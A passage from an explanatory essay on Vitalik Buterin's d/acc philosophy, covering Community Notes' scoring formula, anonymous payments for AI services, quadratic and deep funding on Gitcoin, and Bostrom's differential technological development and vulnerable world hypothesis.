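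Buterin has other standards besides neutrality. Some blockchain communities pay miners generously and developers nothing, because it is easy to verify who mined a block but hard to verify who wrote useful code. He objects that this treats every miner alike but leaves other work the community needs underfunded. He would accept an imperfectly neutral rule as a stopgap, preferably with a time limit, and names quadratic funding as one better approach.

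### Community Notes

Community Notes, on X (formerly Twitter), applies these ideas to what Buterin calls info defense. Users write notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate them. X looks for notes liked by people who usually disagree with each other, because choosing the most popular notes would let the larger political camp use them to attack the smaller one.

X publishes the program. It scores a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The core of it predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

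predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- *i*ᵤ is the user's generosity. Some people rate nearly everything helpful.
- *i*ₙ is the note's own helpfulness, and decides whether the note appears.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the prediction. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers it.

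The program searches for the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. It has no labels for who is on the left or the right, so the scale emerges from who tends to agree with whom. The program also penalizes large values, more heavily for the *i* terms than for the *f* terms. As a result, when shared viewpoint can explain a note's popularity, the program attributes little of that popularity to the note being helpful.

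Suppose ten people rate two notes. The program has already placed eight of the raters at +1 and two at −1. The baseline is 0.3, and no rater is unusually generous. We leave out the penalty to keep the arithmetic short.

All eight people at +1 find Note A helpful, and both people at −1 reject it. The formula has to give 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0, which gives *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 0.5. Six of the eight people at +1 find Note B helpful and two don't. At −1, one person finds it helpful and the other somewhat helpful. Both groups average 0.75, so *i*ₙ = 0.45 and *f*ₙ = 0.

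Note A has the higher average rating, 0.8 against 0.75. But in the basic version of the program, a note needs an *i*ₙ of about 0.4 to appear, so X would show Note B but not Note A.

Community Notes does well on the first two of Buterin's rules but worse on the other two. The formula doesn't refer to any party or opinion, and outsiders can download the code and ratings to check the results. But few users could explain the formula, and X has revised and extended the program several times. Someone who already distrusts X has to rely on specialists to say that the program is fair.

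Buterin still admires Community Notes, and a version of his 2025 essay on ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, lists it among the defensive tools that were continuing to do good. The formula can't show whether the notes do good, because it measures agreement rather than truth. An accurate note will stay hidden if one camp refuses to rate it helpful, and a note that appears after most people have seen the post will protect few of them.

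### Private access to AI

In February 2026 Buterin extended the same approach to AI. According to crypto.news' *Vitalik Buterin rekindles Ethereum AI debate*, he was answering a suggestion to "work on AGI", or artificial general intelligence. In his reply on X he again objected to indiscriminate acceleration, and HODL FM quotes him as saying that Ethereum is about "choosing a positive direction". He wanted people to be able to use AI privately and check its work, and AI programs to be able to pay one another through Ethereum. Programs that can trade don't need to belong to one organization, and he wants economies "to enable more decentralized authority".

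He appealed to the cypherpunks again. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin presents near term vision for Ethereum and AI* quotes him invoking "the vision that cypherpunk radicals have always dreamed of". The first tool he proposes is a language model that runs on your own computer, so that no company receives your questions. This matters because courts may be able to demand chatbot logs. But the best models need expensive hardware, so he also wants people to be able to pay for a company's model without giving their names.

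In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin describe how such payments could work. "ZK" stands for "zero-knowledge", and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

1. You deposit money in a program on the blockchain, which records a scrambled version of your secret number.
2. With each question you use up a numbered ticket and set aside the maximum price. You attach a zero-knowledge proof that you are one of the depositors and have enough credit. The company can't tell which depositor you are, or whether two questions came from the same person.
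3. The company answers and signs a refund for whatever you didn't spend.

The number of tickets used, multiplied by the maximum price, cannot exceed your deposit plus your refunds. If you deposit $10 and the maximum price is $1, you can ask ten questions. If each one costs only 40 cents, you'll have collected $6 in refunds by then and can ask six more.

A cheat might use one ticket for two questions. To prevent this, each question reveals one point on a straight line whose height at zero is the secret number. Say the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step. One question might reveal the point (2, 13), which is useless alone because countless lines run through it. A second question with the same ticket might reveal (4, 19). Only one line passes through both points, so anyone can follow it back to zero, find the 7 and claim the deposit. A separate deposit covers abuse, such as asking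 for help to build a weapon. The company can destroy that money but can't keep it, so it has no financial reason to make false accusations.

Other developers found weaknesses in the system. A former Hugging Face engineer replied that a company could use the length and timing of the answers to group questions by user, much as observers could with the early remailers. He added that a company could overstate the cost of an answer, and an anonymous customer couldn't complain without giving up anonymity. He suggested fixed prices for a few sizes of request. Another critic doubted that there was any market for the system, because people who care about privacy will run their own models and users may reveal who they are in their questions. Defenders answered that hiding the payment and hiding the question are separate problems. That's true, but users may overestimate their privacy if only the payment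 is hidden.

### Hidden choices and hidden trust

Neutral rules still contain choices, as Buterin acknowledges. He notes that mining rewards favor people with cheap electricity and that markets favor the wealthy. Community Notes gives agreement across a divide more weight than a majority, which is also a design choice. A rule can also look neutral while hiding who is in charge. Many blockchain projects give each coin one vote, and anyone can buy coins. But Buterin suspects that this has seemed safe only because a close-knit group of insiders holds so many coins. If ownership spread out, an attacker could more easily bribe coin holders or borrow their votes.

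His defense is that neutrality comes in degrees and that people should be able to leave. If users think a blockchain's rules have become unfair, they can copy its software and records and continue under different rules. This works better for software than for a social network, where leaving means losing your audience. Being able to leave also doesn't settle which goals to write into the rules, which is an awkward question for a movement that openly favors defense.

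Removing a bank may also leave users trusting other people who are harder to see. *Trust in blockchain-based systems*, an entry in Internet Policy Review, describes an unresolved dispute over whether blockchains reduce trust or merely move it. Spode, in *Explore the Vitalki Buterin trust model*, argues that they move it. Most users can't read the code, so they rely on auditors to tell them whether a system needs only one of many participants to behave as expected or depends on a single one. Spode also disputes Buterin's definition of trust, arguing that expecting people to do something isn't the same as trusting them to do it.

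Buterin writes that blockchain applications are "never fully trustless", and that even correct software depends on a few people somewhere catching the bugs. He compares straining to remove the last bit of trust elsewhere to fitting a steel door when the windows are open. As remedies, the essay that FEE reprinted recommends that several teams write competing versions of the software, that different organizations employ the developers, and that more people learn enough to criticize a bad proposal.

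This answer works well for software, which anyone with the skill can read, but less well for hardware. In the February 2026 post, Buterin relied partly on chips with a sealed area that can certify which program is running inside it. In a later revision of his essay, Szabo discussed a similar device, a secure circuit board on which the programmer Hal Finney ran a form of digital money. Users could check remotely that the board was running the right code. Szabo thought this was a real improvement, because the manufacturer didn't install the code or run the server, but he acknowledged that users still had to trust the manufacturer. If every participant buys the same chip, a flaw or secret back door in it can compromise all of them at once.

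## Ethereum's attempts to fund public goods

A system designed without a trusted middleman usually has nobody who can collect a fee. A bank can charge for keeping its ledger, but if the developers of an open protocol tried to charge, users could copy the software and run it without the fee. The people who fix the protocol's bugs still need an income.

Open software is a public good. It benefits many people whether or not they pay, so markets tend to supply too little of it. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) extend the term to anything for which serving one more user costs much less than the average cost of making it. They criticize each of the usual remedies. States can fund public goods through taxes and votes, but a majority may ignore something that matters enormously to a few. Companies can exclude people who don't pay, but this turns away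 users who would have cost nothing to serve. Charities are flexible, but outside small groups their donors often seek status.

Buterin concludes in *d/acc* that his program needs public-goods funding, because minimizing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". Some firms earn money from open-source products, including several that the pandemic-defense fund Balvi supports. But the leading projects in vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and anti-aging medicine are proprietary. He thinks this makes the public trust them less and care more about which team wins than about whether the defenses arrive in time.

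He accepts two criticisms of public-goods funding. Governments have long used it to justify central planning, and the money tends to go to projects that sound good and to insiders who use their social connections. He answers the criticism about central planning with a formula he helped invent.

### Deriving quadratic funding

Suppose 100 people use a program, and $F of development is worth 2√F dollars to each of them. Once the program has $1, another dollar is worth slightly less than $1 to any single user, so ordinary donations stop there. But that dollar would be worth almost $100 to all the users together. The group would gain from spending up to $10,000, at which point another dollar is worth one cent to each user and $1 to all of them. A majority vote would usually do better than donations, but its result depends on the median voter's preference, while the best amount depends on the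 average benefit to users.

Buterin and his co-authors started from a common feeling about taxes: people would often pay a little more if everyone else did too, but not alone. They wanted a rule that makes each donor's choice feel like that collective one. If you supply a hundredth of a project's support, each extra dollar from you should raise its funding by $100, as though the other 99 supporters had matched you. The formula follows from this requirement:

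1. Measure each person's support by some function *h* of her contribution *c*. Add everyone's support to get a total, *H*, and let the funding be some function *g* of *H*.
2. An extra dollar from her raises funding at the rate *g*′(*H*) × *h*′(*c*), where the prime marks a rate of change. Set this equal to *H* / *h*(*c*), which is 100 for someone who supplies a hundredth of the support.
3. The two sides match if *g*′ is proportional to *H* and *h*′ is proportional to 1/*h*. That makes *g* a square and *h* a square root.
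4. A project with no donors should get nothing, and a project with one donor should get exactly what she gave. This fixes the remaining constants.

The result is quadratic funding:

funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If the 100 users give $1 each, the program receives 100² = $10,000, the best amount. An extra cent from one of them would add about a dollar of funding, but that dollar is worth only one cent to her, so she has no reason to change her gift. The same logic works for other values. Each person stops giving when the value to her of another dollar of funding equals her share of the support. The shares add up to one, so that dollar is worth exactly $1 to everyone together.

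If one person gives $100 to a project, the project receives (√100)² = $100, because the formula treats a project with a single supporter as a private purchase. But if she splits her $100 equally among 100 fake accounts, the project receives $10,000. If the project is her own, she gets back her $100 plus $9,900 of other people's money. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

A tax or a sponsor has to cover that $9,900 even when all the donors are honest, and the proof assumes that donors ignore this cost. If the 100 users paid for the match through equal taxes and considered those taxes when deciding how much to donate, total funding would be about $2,500. An outside sponsor largely removes this problem, but sponsors have limited money.

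### When the matching money is limited

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl propose a mixture for sponsors with a limited budget, such as one-tenth of the quadratic amount plus nine-tenths of the plain donations. If 100 users still gave $1 each, the program would get $1,000 + $90 = $1,090. But an extra cent now adds only about 11 cents of funding, so they would cut back to about 11 cents each. The program would then get about $119, which is still far more than the $1 it would get from ordinary donations. The shortfall is roughly proportional across widely supported projects, so the sponsor's money still goes where it does the most good.

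The paper also includes an example of fraud under the same one-tenth rule. Someone who poses as 20 donors and gives $1 as each of them pays $20 and receives 0.1 × 20² = $40. Buterin and his co-authors conclude that fraud becomes profitable only above ten identities. That threshold is too high, because their calculation omits the nine-tenths of the donations that the rule also pays to the fraudster's project, another $18 in this example. Under the full formula, even two identities giving $1 each are profitable, returning $2.20 on $2.

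Collusion among real people is harder to sustain than fraud by one person with many fake accounts. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project and split the proceeds. By the paper's arithmetic, the project receives $1 million and each member makes a profit of $9,000. A member who secretly contributes nothing saves $1,000 while her payout falls by only $199, leaving her $801 better off. The paper therefore expects such cartels to collapse unless members can watch and punish one another. A fraudster with 100 accounts doesn't have this problem, so the paper insists on checking identities. It also acknowledges the paradox that a formula meant to build communities is safe only where donors don't already have strong ties.

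### Gitcoin's record

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, has run matching rounds since 2019. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes a typical round, in which the organizers vet a list of projects and collect $50,000 to $200,000 from foundations and companies. They calculate each project's quadratic match, then reduce all the matches by the same proportion so that the total fits the pool.

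Suppose the matching pool is $1,080. Project A has 100 donors who each give $1, which earns a full match of $9,900. Project B has ten donors who each give $10, which earns a full match of $900. The pool is divided in proportion to the full matches, so A receives $990 and B receives $90. If a fraudster enters her own project and poses as 100 donors giving $1 each, she receives $517, A's match falls to $517 and B's falls to $47. The fixed pool limits how much she can steal from the sponsors, but the money she takes would otherwise have gone to the honest projects.

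Gitcoin distributed tens of millions of dollars over its first 23 rounds, including about $2.2 million in round 20, $933,000 in round 21 and $1.4 million in round 23. Round 24, which opened in October 2025 and continued into 2026, distributed about $1.8 million. Its two main quadratic rounds accounted for $300,000 of that. According to Gitcoin's summary of the round, about 1,300 people gave $36,657 to 78 projects, down from $95,278 for 235 projects in round 23. The average donor gave less than $30 but steered more than $200 of other people's money, which gives donors a good reason to create second accounts.

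Gitcoin requires donors in these rounds to reach a minimum identity score. A separate round for privacy projects used encrypted votes, so that a briber couldn't check whether a voter had kept the bargain. Gitcoin reports that this prevented vote-buying, though successful bribery would be hard to detect. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) argues that fake accounts also defeat similar rules meant to limit the power of the rich in blockchain votes. If each account's votes equal the square root of its coins, someone with 10,000 coins in one account has 100 votes, but she has 10,000 votes if she spreads the coins over 10,000 accounts.

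This record only partly supports Buterin's reply about central planning. He argues that a credibly neutral formula keeps elites from deciding who gets what, and no official at Gitcoin sets each grant. But people still decide which projects may enter, what proves that a donor is real, and how much one project can receive. In the larger of the two rounds, ten of the 55 projects hit the $10,000 cap and together received half of the pool. Gitcoin concluded that decisions had become concentrated in a single team, and it handed round 24's six subject areas to separate operators. A better answer to the critics is that the sponsors gave willingly, whereas a planner can tax. But relying on voluntary giving also keeps the sums small. Round 24 had $1.8 million for everything from programming tools to reforestation, far less than it costs to develop a vaccine.

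### Popularity contests

Miller and his co-authors interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds. Six complained that quadratic funding favored the most popular projects. One said donors chose projects they knew or were connected to, and another thought donors didn't have time to read all the descriptions. One of the six also saw "a correcting force", because projects that promoted themselves without delivering eventually lost support.

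The paper traces the problem to the assumption that donors are selfish. Suppose two people would benefit from Project A and only one from Project B, but B's beneficiary has 97 friends who donate for her sake. If everyone gives $1, A's two donors earn it a full match of $2 and B's 98 donors earn it $9,506, so B takes nearly the whole matching pool. When donors care about one another, a project may raise more by advertising to people with many friends than by improving its product.

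Ordinary quadratic funding rewards every pair of donors who support the same project. Their remedy rewards pairs of groups instead, and leaves out anyone who belongs to both groups in a pair. A club can no longer multiply its match just by recruiting members, and a project does best when people from separate circles support it, much like a note on Community Notes.

Organizers used the new rule, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction in late 2023. All eight managers thought it distributed money better. That is encouraging, though the sample is small and Weyl helped invent both formulas. Half of the managers worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since a small gift no longer guaranteed a larger match. Because Gitcoin had little data about its donors, it treated everyone who gave to the same project as a group. One manager pointed out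 that this reduced the influence of people who had independently reached the same good conclusion.

### Paying to take money away

An early dispute over Gitcoin's fourth funding round gave Buterin one of his arguments for d/acc. Some of the round's highest earners were Twitter influencers, whose work some people considered harmful. Buterin recalls in *My techno-optimism* that he blamed the funding formula, which let donors signal that something was a public good but not that it was a public bad, so a fully neutral system "would fund both sides of a war". For round 5 he proposed negative contributions, which would let people pay to reduce a project's funding.

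The 2018 paper had already shown how to count contributions against a project, by subtracting their square roots before squaring the total. If 100 people give $1 for a project and ten give $1 against it, the project gets (100 − 10)² = $8,100, so the opponents spend $10 to remove $1,900. In theory this is the right result, because the formula then counts harms the same way as benefits. The paper suggested that opponents might act as a "vigilante enforcer" against fraud, but also warned that people might use the option against speech they disliked. Buterin writes that "lots of people hated it" when Gitcoin's users encountered the idea.

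He concluded from this that groups in general handle harms much worse than benefits, with mob justice as the standard example of decentralized government going wrong. Even democratic organizations often leave decisions about harms to a central board. Sometimes people can tolerate weirdos and jerks for the sake of freedom. Where they can't, he recommends defensive technology, because it leaves less to vote on. People who can block abusive accounts themselves have less need to fight over censorship, and quick access to vaccines reduces the authorities' need to go after people who spread the disease.

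The unpopularity of one Gitcoin feature is weak evidence about human psychology, since users may have been able to judge harm but disliked paying to take money from their colleagues. The episode is much stronger evidence of where d/acc came from. Buterin describes it in the 2023 essay shortly before he credits effective altruists, whose literature gave him the principle of favoring defense. The failed experiment in Ethereum gave him his own reason to support that principle.

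### Paying for what has already worked

Retroactive funding avoids some of the guesswork by rewarding projects for what they have already achieved. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines four rounds run by Optimism, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. Projects submitted evidence of their impact, and a selected group of experts called badgeholders divided the money.

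Optimism used quadratic voting in the first round, averages in the second and versions of the median in the last two. Yu and colleagues, whose work a grant from Optimism's foundation partly supported, found a weakness in each:

- **Quadratic voting** rewards trading votes. A badgeholder who puts 100 tokens on her favorite project gives it √100 = 10 votes. If she and a colleague each split their tokens between their two favorites, each project gets √50 + √50 = 14.1.
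- **Averages** are vulnerable if they leave out people who gave nothing. Ten opponents who each give a project a tiny amount can halve the average that ten supporters gave it. Counting every blank as a zero prevents this.
- **Medians** suffer from the same trick. If five people give a project 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the median is 30, but two opponents who give almost nothing pull it down to 20. Counting the blanks doesn't help here, because a project that most badgeholders skipped would have a median of zero.

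No alternative rule is perfect. Yu and colleagues cite a theorem that any voting system with more than two options either has a dictator or sometimes rewards tactical voting. Buterin writes in *The end of my childhood* (2024) that he spent much of his first five years in crypto looking for a provably optimal way to make group decisions. Impossibility results like that theorem convinced him he wouldn't find one, and that culture and coordination among participants mattered more than anything in his models.

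He also concedes in the 2025 essay that badgeholders make funding less of a popularity contest but make it more valuable to know a badgeholder. A reward paid after the work also doesn't cover anyone's living costs during it. Gitcoin's *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round*, which ran until March 2026, combined the two approaches and gave 12 projects $83,800 of its $123,800 in advance.

### Deep funding

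Popularity especially hurts software that nobody sees. Users donate to the app on their screen, while the library underneath it, which one person may maintain in his spare time, gets nothing. Gitcoin reached the same conclusion after round 24, when it judged quadratic funding alone "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. Buterin's latest answer is deep funding, which works in four steps:

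1. Jurors compare two projects at a time. They say which one contributed more to some third project, and by how much.
2. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates all the contributions, including those that no juror has looked at.
3. The organizers score the models by how well they match the jurors' answers, and use the best model or mixture of models.
4. Money follows the resulting "dependency graph", a map of which projects rely on which. If a wallet earns $40,000 and owes a quarter of its success to a library, $10,000 goes to the library.

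Buterin favors narrow questions because people answer broad ones badly. In one study, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. He also expects jurors who get only a few questions to think longer about each and answer better.

The first results give Buterin mixed support. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors in a trial for which he had put up $200,000. Jurors agreed 89 percent of the time when the projects were very different but only 63 percent when they were similar, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Longer thinking didn't improve the answers. The analysis nevertheless concluded that the method was ready for wider use. That seems reasonable for telling vital projects from minor ones, but less so for dividing money among similar projects.

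Early practice also departed from the design. According to *Deep Funding*, a set of notes on how the method has worked so far, organizers hadn't needed a graph because jurors compared every project by its effect on Ethereum as a whole. Comparing two projects is easier than putting a price on one, but asking how each affects Ethereum as a whole is close to the kind of broad question Buterin wanted to avoid.

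Deep funding had its largest test in Round 24, with $350,000 for 98 code repositories. Fifty evaluators made about 500 judgments. If each judgment compared a different pair, they covered about a tenth of the possible pairs, and the models had to estimate the rest. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one contestant had 162 known jury comparisons and reduced the error by 12 percent from a simple starting point. Another expected noisy results because there was little public data and the jurors sometimes disagreed.

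AI also began to take over parts of the jurors' work. A competitor in the 2025 contest reports in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that he had nine language models make 612 comparisons in place of people and led the public leaderboard for a time. In round 24, a model largely determined which new projects could enter, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The developer who collected the jurors' answers for that round built another model to help them vote, as he describes in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Buterin wanted AI to be the engine and humans the steering wheel. If jurors rely on one model's suggestions and other models then compete to match the jurors, humans have less control than he intended.

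Buterin accepts imperfection because markets are far from perfect too. But a company that makes something useless eventually loses its customers, while these contests score models on how closely they agree with the jury, regardless of what the projects later do with the money. If jurors overrate projects they have heard of, the best-scoring model will learn to do the same, and will undervalue the obscure libraries that deep funding was supposed to find.

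## Differential technological development: choosing the order in which technologies arrive

Quadratic and deep funding send money to whatever donors or jurors value, so neither favors defensive technology, such as air filters, over missiles. Buterin took his preference for defensive technology from differential technological development, the idea that people should influence the order in which inventions arrive.

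People practiced differential technological development long before it had a name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests the Mohists as an early example. These followers of the philosopher Mo Zi, in China's Warring States era, tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Sandberg notes that the peaceful order they wanted was authoritarian, so people can favor defense without favoring freedom.

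### A principle for leaky bans

Bostrom (2002) named the principle in *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25 percent, and he doubted that bans could prevent it. Someone will probably build any technology that promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does only a little damage, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban is on tiny robots that can copy themselves in the wild.

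Bostrom argued that people can change how fast particular technologies develop and perhaps which of them comes first. He wanted defenses against hostile nanorobots in place before many governments could build the robots, an idea close to the "active shields" that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed in the 1980s. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. Buterin proposed much the same biological defenses in 2023.

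Other items on Bostrom's list fit poorly with d/acc. He saw a strong initial case for pursuing surveillance technology "as vigorously as possible", because it would help governments enforce regulations. He thought an invention that helps attackers and defenders equally was still an advantage if a "responsible" country developed it. He would also let countries use force, as a last resort, against a country that refused to accept controls on a technology that could end the world.

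Buterin doesn't share this confidence in responsible countries. In *My techno-optimism*, he writes that enthusiasm for military technology seems to require believing that the dominant power will reliably be one of the good guys, now and in the future. d/acc kept Bostrom's rule about timing but little of the politics that first came with it.

### If someone will invent it anyway

Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he answered people who think it is futile to steer technology. *Differential technological development*, an introduction posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an exchange from the book in which a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a field because she fears the technology it might lead to. Scientists reply that if the technology is feasible, somebody will develop it regardless of her scruples.

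Bostrom accepted, for the sake of argument, what he called the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. He had put forward the conjecture before, including in a 2009 chapter, according to the forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture*.

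He noticed, though, that scientists almost never use this argument against an increase in their own funding, even though the public could save its money if researchers abroad will do the same work anyway. Self-interest or national interest may explain the double standard. Suppose an invention brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the whole world. Bostrom imagines a fairly altruistic researcher announcing that a device will soon destroy the world, and adding, "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" She expects the harm whatever she does, so she may decide to secure the benefit for her country.

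His reply to the scientists is that it also matters when people develop a technology, who does it and in what circumstances. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If research continues, people will eventually develop every important capability, including the dangerous ones.
2. A dangerous technology does less harm if protection against it is ready first, or soon afterwards.
3. Funders, regulators and researchers can change how quickly particular technologies arrive.
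4. They can sometimes tell in advance which technologies will protect people and which will endanger them.
5. So they should slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

The opening premise is a concession to the critics. If it is false, the case for steering is stronger, because people could permanently abandon some inventions.

Suppose a new weapon carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in every year that it exists without a defense. If the defense takes ten years to follow, the total chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If it takes five years, the chance is about 10 percent. Delaying the weapon by five years reduces the risk as much as developing the defense five years sooner. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's argument and work almost entirely on protective technologies, which is mostly what Buterin recommends.

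### From inventions to ideas and budgets

Wisdom, like technology, can arrive too late. Bostrom's 2002 paper had already recommended international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle to knowledge in general and called it "differential intellectual progress". For AI, this meant solving the scientific and philosophical problems of safety before making the systems very powerful. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued in 2013 that people with quite different values could support this, because most of them would gain if reflection and cooperation stayed ahead of engineering.

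This wider version fits part of d/acc better than the language of defense does. Buterin admires pol.is, a program that helps divided communities find points of agreement, and in *My techno-optimism* he calls such tools "democracy acceleration". Muehlhauser and Salamon's category could include them, but Buterin doesn't credit it, so this is only a resemblance.

The version he does cite is *Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and three colleagues, including Sandberg. When they announced the preprint, they noted that the concept had already been widely discussed, but "within a limited community". The paper presents the concept to governments and funders, using climate policy as the model, where people are already reducing the damage from fossil fuels by developing cleaner energy sources sooner.

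Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three classes of technology that reduce risk:

- **Safety technologies** make a risky technology itself less dangerous. For example, an electronic lock can keep a nuclear warhead from arming without the right code.
- **Defensive technologies** protect people from a risky technology without altering it, as a vaccine might protect them from an engineered virus.
- **Substitute technologies** provide a similar benefit at less risk. A solar farm can replace a coal plant.

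Buterin named his program after defense, but it also includes substitutes. He wants companies to build AI tools that people direct instead of highly autonomous agents. A drawing tool that takes instructions from an artist may reduce demand for autonomous agents, though it doesn't protect anyone from a rogue one.

Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that governments consider these relationships when they set research budgets and regulate technology. Philanthropists could do the same with their grants, and companies with their social responsibility policies. For example, a health ministry worried about engineered viruses could review all the biology research it funds, and pay for better masks and vaccines before techniques that make viruses easier to modify.

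They became more modest about the idea. The paper's original version proposed a "responsible innovation principle". The later version, last revised in December 2023, offers "one lens" for finding options that officials would still have to judge on other grounds. Buterin, by contrast, was turning the same idea into a philosophy for technology as a whole that winter.

### The urn of inventions

All of this assumes that protection can eventually catch up. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would follow if it couldn't. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, so Bostrom writes, "Our strategy is to hope that there is no black ball."

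His main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He then imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard couldn't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and explaining would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some would guess correctly.

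Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

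He describes four ways in which this could happen:

- **Easy nukes.** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough. If one person in a million would destroy a city, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 of them.
- **Safe first strike.** Powerful states gain by attacking first. In the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate from submarines that the other couldn't find. Had they been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to attack before the other did.
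- **Worse global warming.** Huge numbers of people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, and the total is ruinous. Bostrom imagines a planet that warms by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.
- **Surprising strangelets.** A technology has a hidden flaw, such as a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Analysts put the chance of that accident near zero, but analysts make mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, and it yielded 15.

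Differential technological development can gain time in such a world, but Bostrom grants that it isn't a lasting solution if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

Making people kinder wouldn't help much either. Suppose a million people are willing to use an easy weapon to devastate civilization, and that doing so might require anywhere from one to a million of them, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the weapon requires more than 500,000 users. The range from 500,000 to a million is about 0.3 of a tenfold range, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. There are six tenfold ranges in total, so the risk falls by only about 5 percent. Bostrom estimates that a halving would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

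He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require two things the world lacks: preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction, and effective global governance. Global governance is needed because a state that watches every citizen can still launch a first strike or refuse to sign a climate treaty.

### The freedom tag

To illustrate this policing, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI programs blur intimate body parts, classify what the wearer's hands are doing, and send anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can ask for a better view or dispatch a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can monitor them. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world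 would take less than 1 percent of global economic output.

He doesn't endorse it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also warns that he has left out the arguments against surveillance and global governance, and that readers shouldn't infer that he finds those arguments weak. For biology he suggests narrower measures, such as background checks on the staff of certain laboratories. Even so, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis: Nick Bostrom's New Paper*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that he reconsider the passage before publishing it.

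Buterin uses the tag in *d/acc* to illustrate the centralized control he rejects. His portrayal is blunter than Bostrom's position, but it's a reasonable guide to where Bostrom's argument leads if black balls exist. Buterin cites Covid as evidence that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He writes that government-funded research may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that coercive distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash. The origin of the virus remains disputed. The other examples show that central authorities can make serious mistakes, though a decentralized response might have led to different ones.

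How far this answers Bostrom depends on whether a defense exists. If filters, tests and vaccines can make an engineered virus survivable, governments have less reason to watch everybody, and Buterin's program works as he hopes. These defenses wouldn't help if anyone could destroy a city with glass and a battery. Buterin concedes that defensive technology doesn't work in every domain. His emergency brake for AI would also be a form of central control, though it would exempt consumer laptops.

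### Doubts about steering

People trying to steer technology may not know what effects it will have. Bostrom cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people can change a technology's course while it is young but can't yet foresee its effects, and that by the time they see the effects, it has become hard to change. Sandbrink and colleagues answer that prediction and intervention are both "sometimes viable", which is a modest claim and probably correct. In some cases, the risks far outweigh the benefits. For example, enriching uranium with lasers might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also make it easier to produce a bomb in a small, hidden plant. Bostrom advises scientists to avoid this research and work instead on detecting secret weapons programs and disease outbreaks.

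Closer cases can reverse when one assumption changes. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because it could help people survive nanotechnology and they would have to face its dangers sooner or later anyway. Buterin treats superintelligence as the most worrying technology of all. Some invented numbers show how the same principle can support either view:

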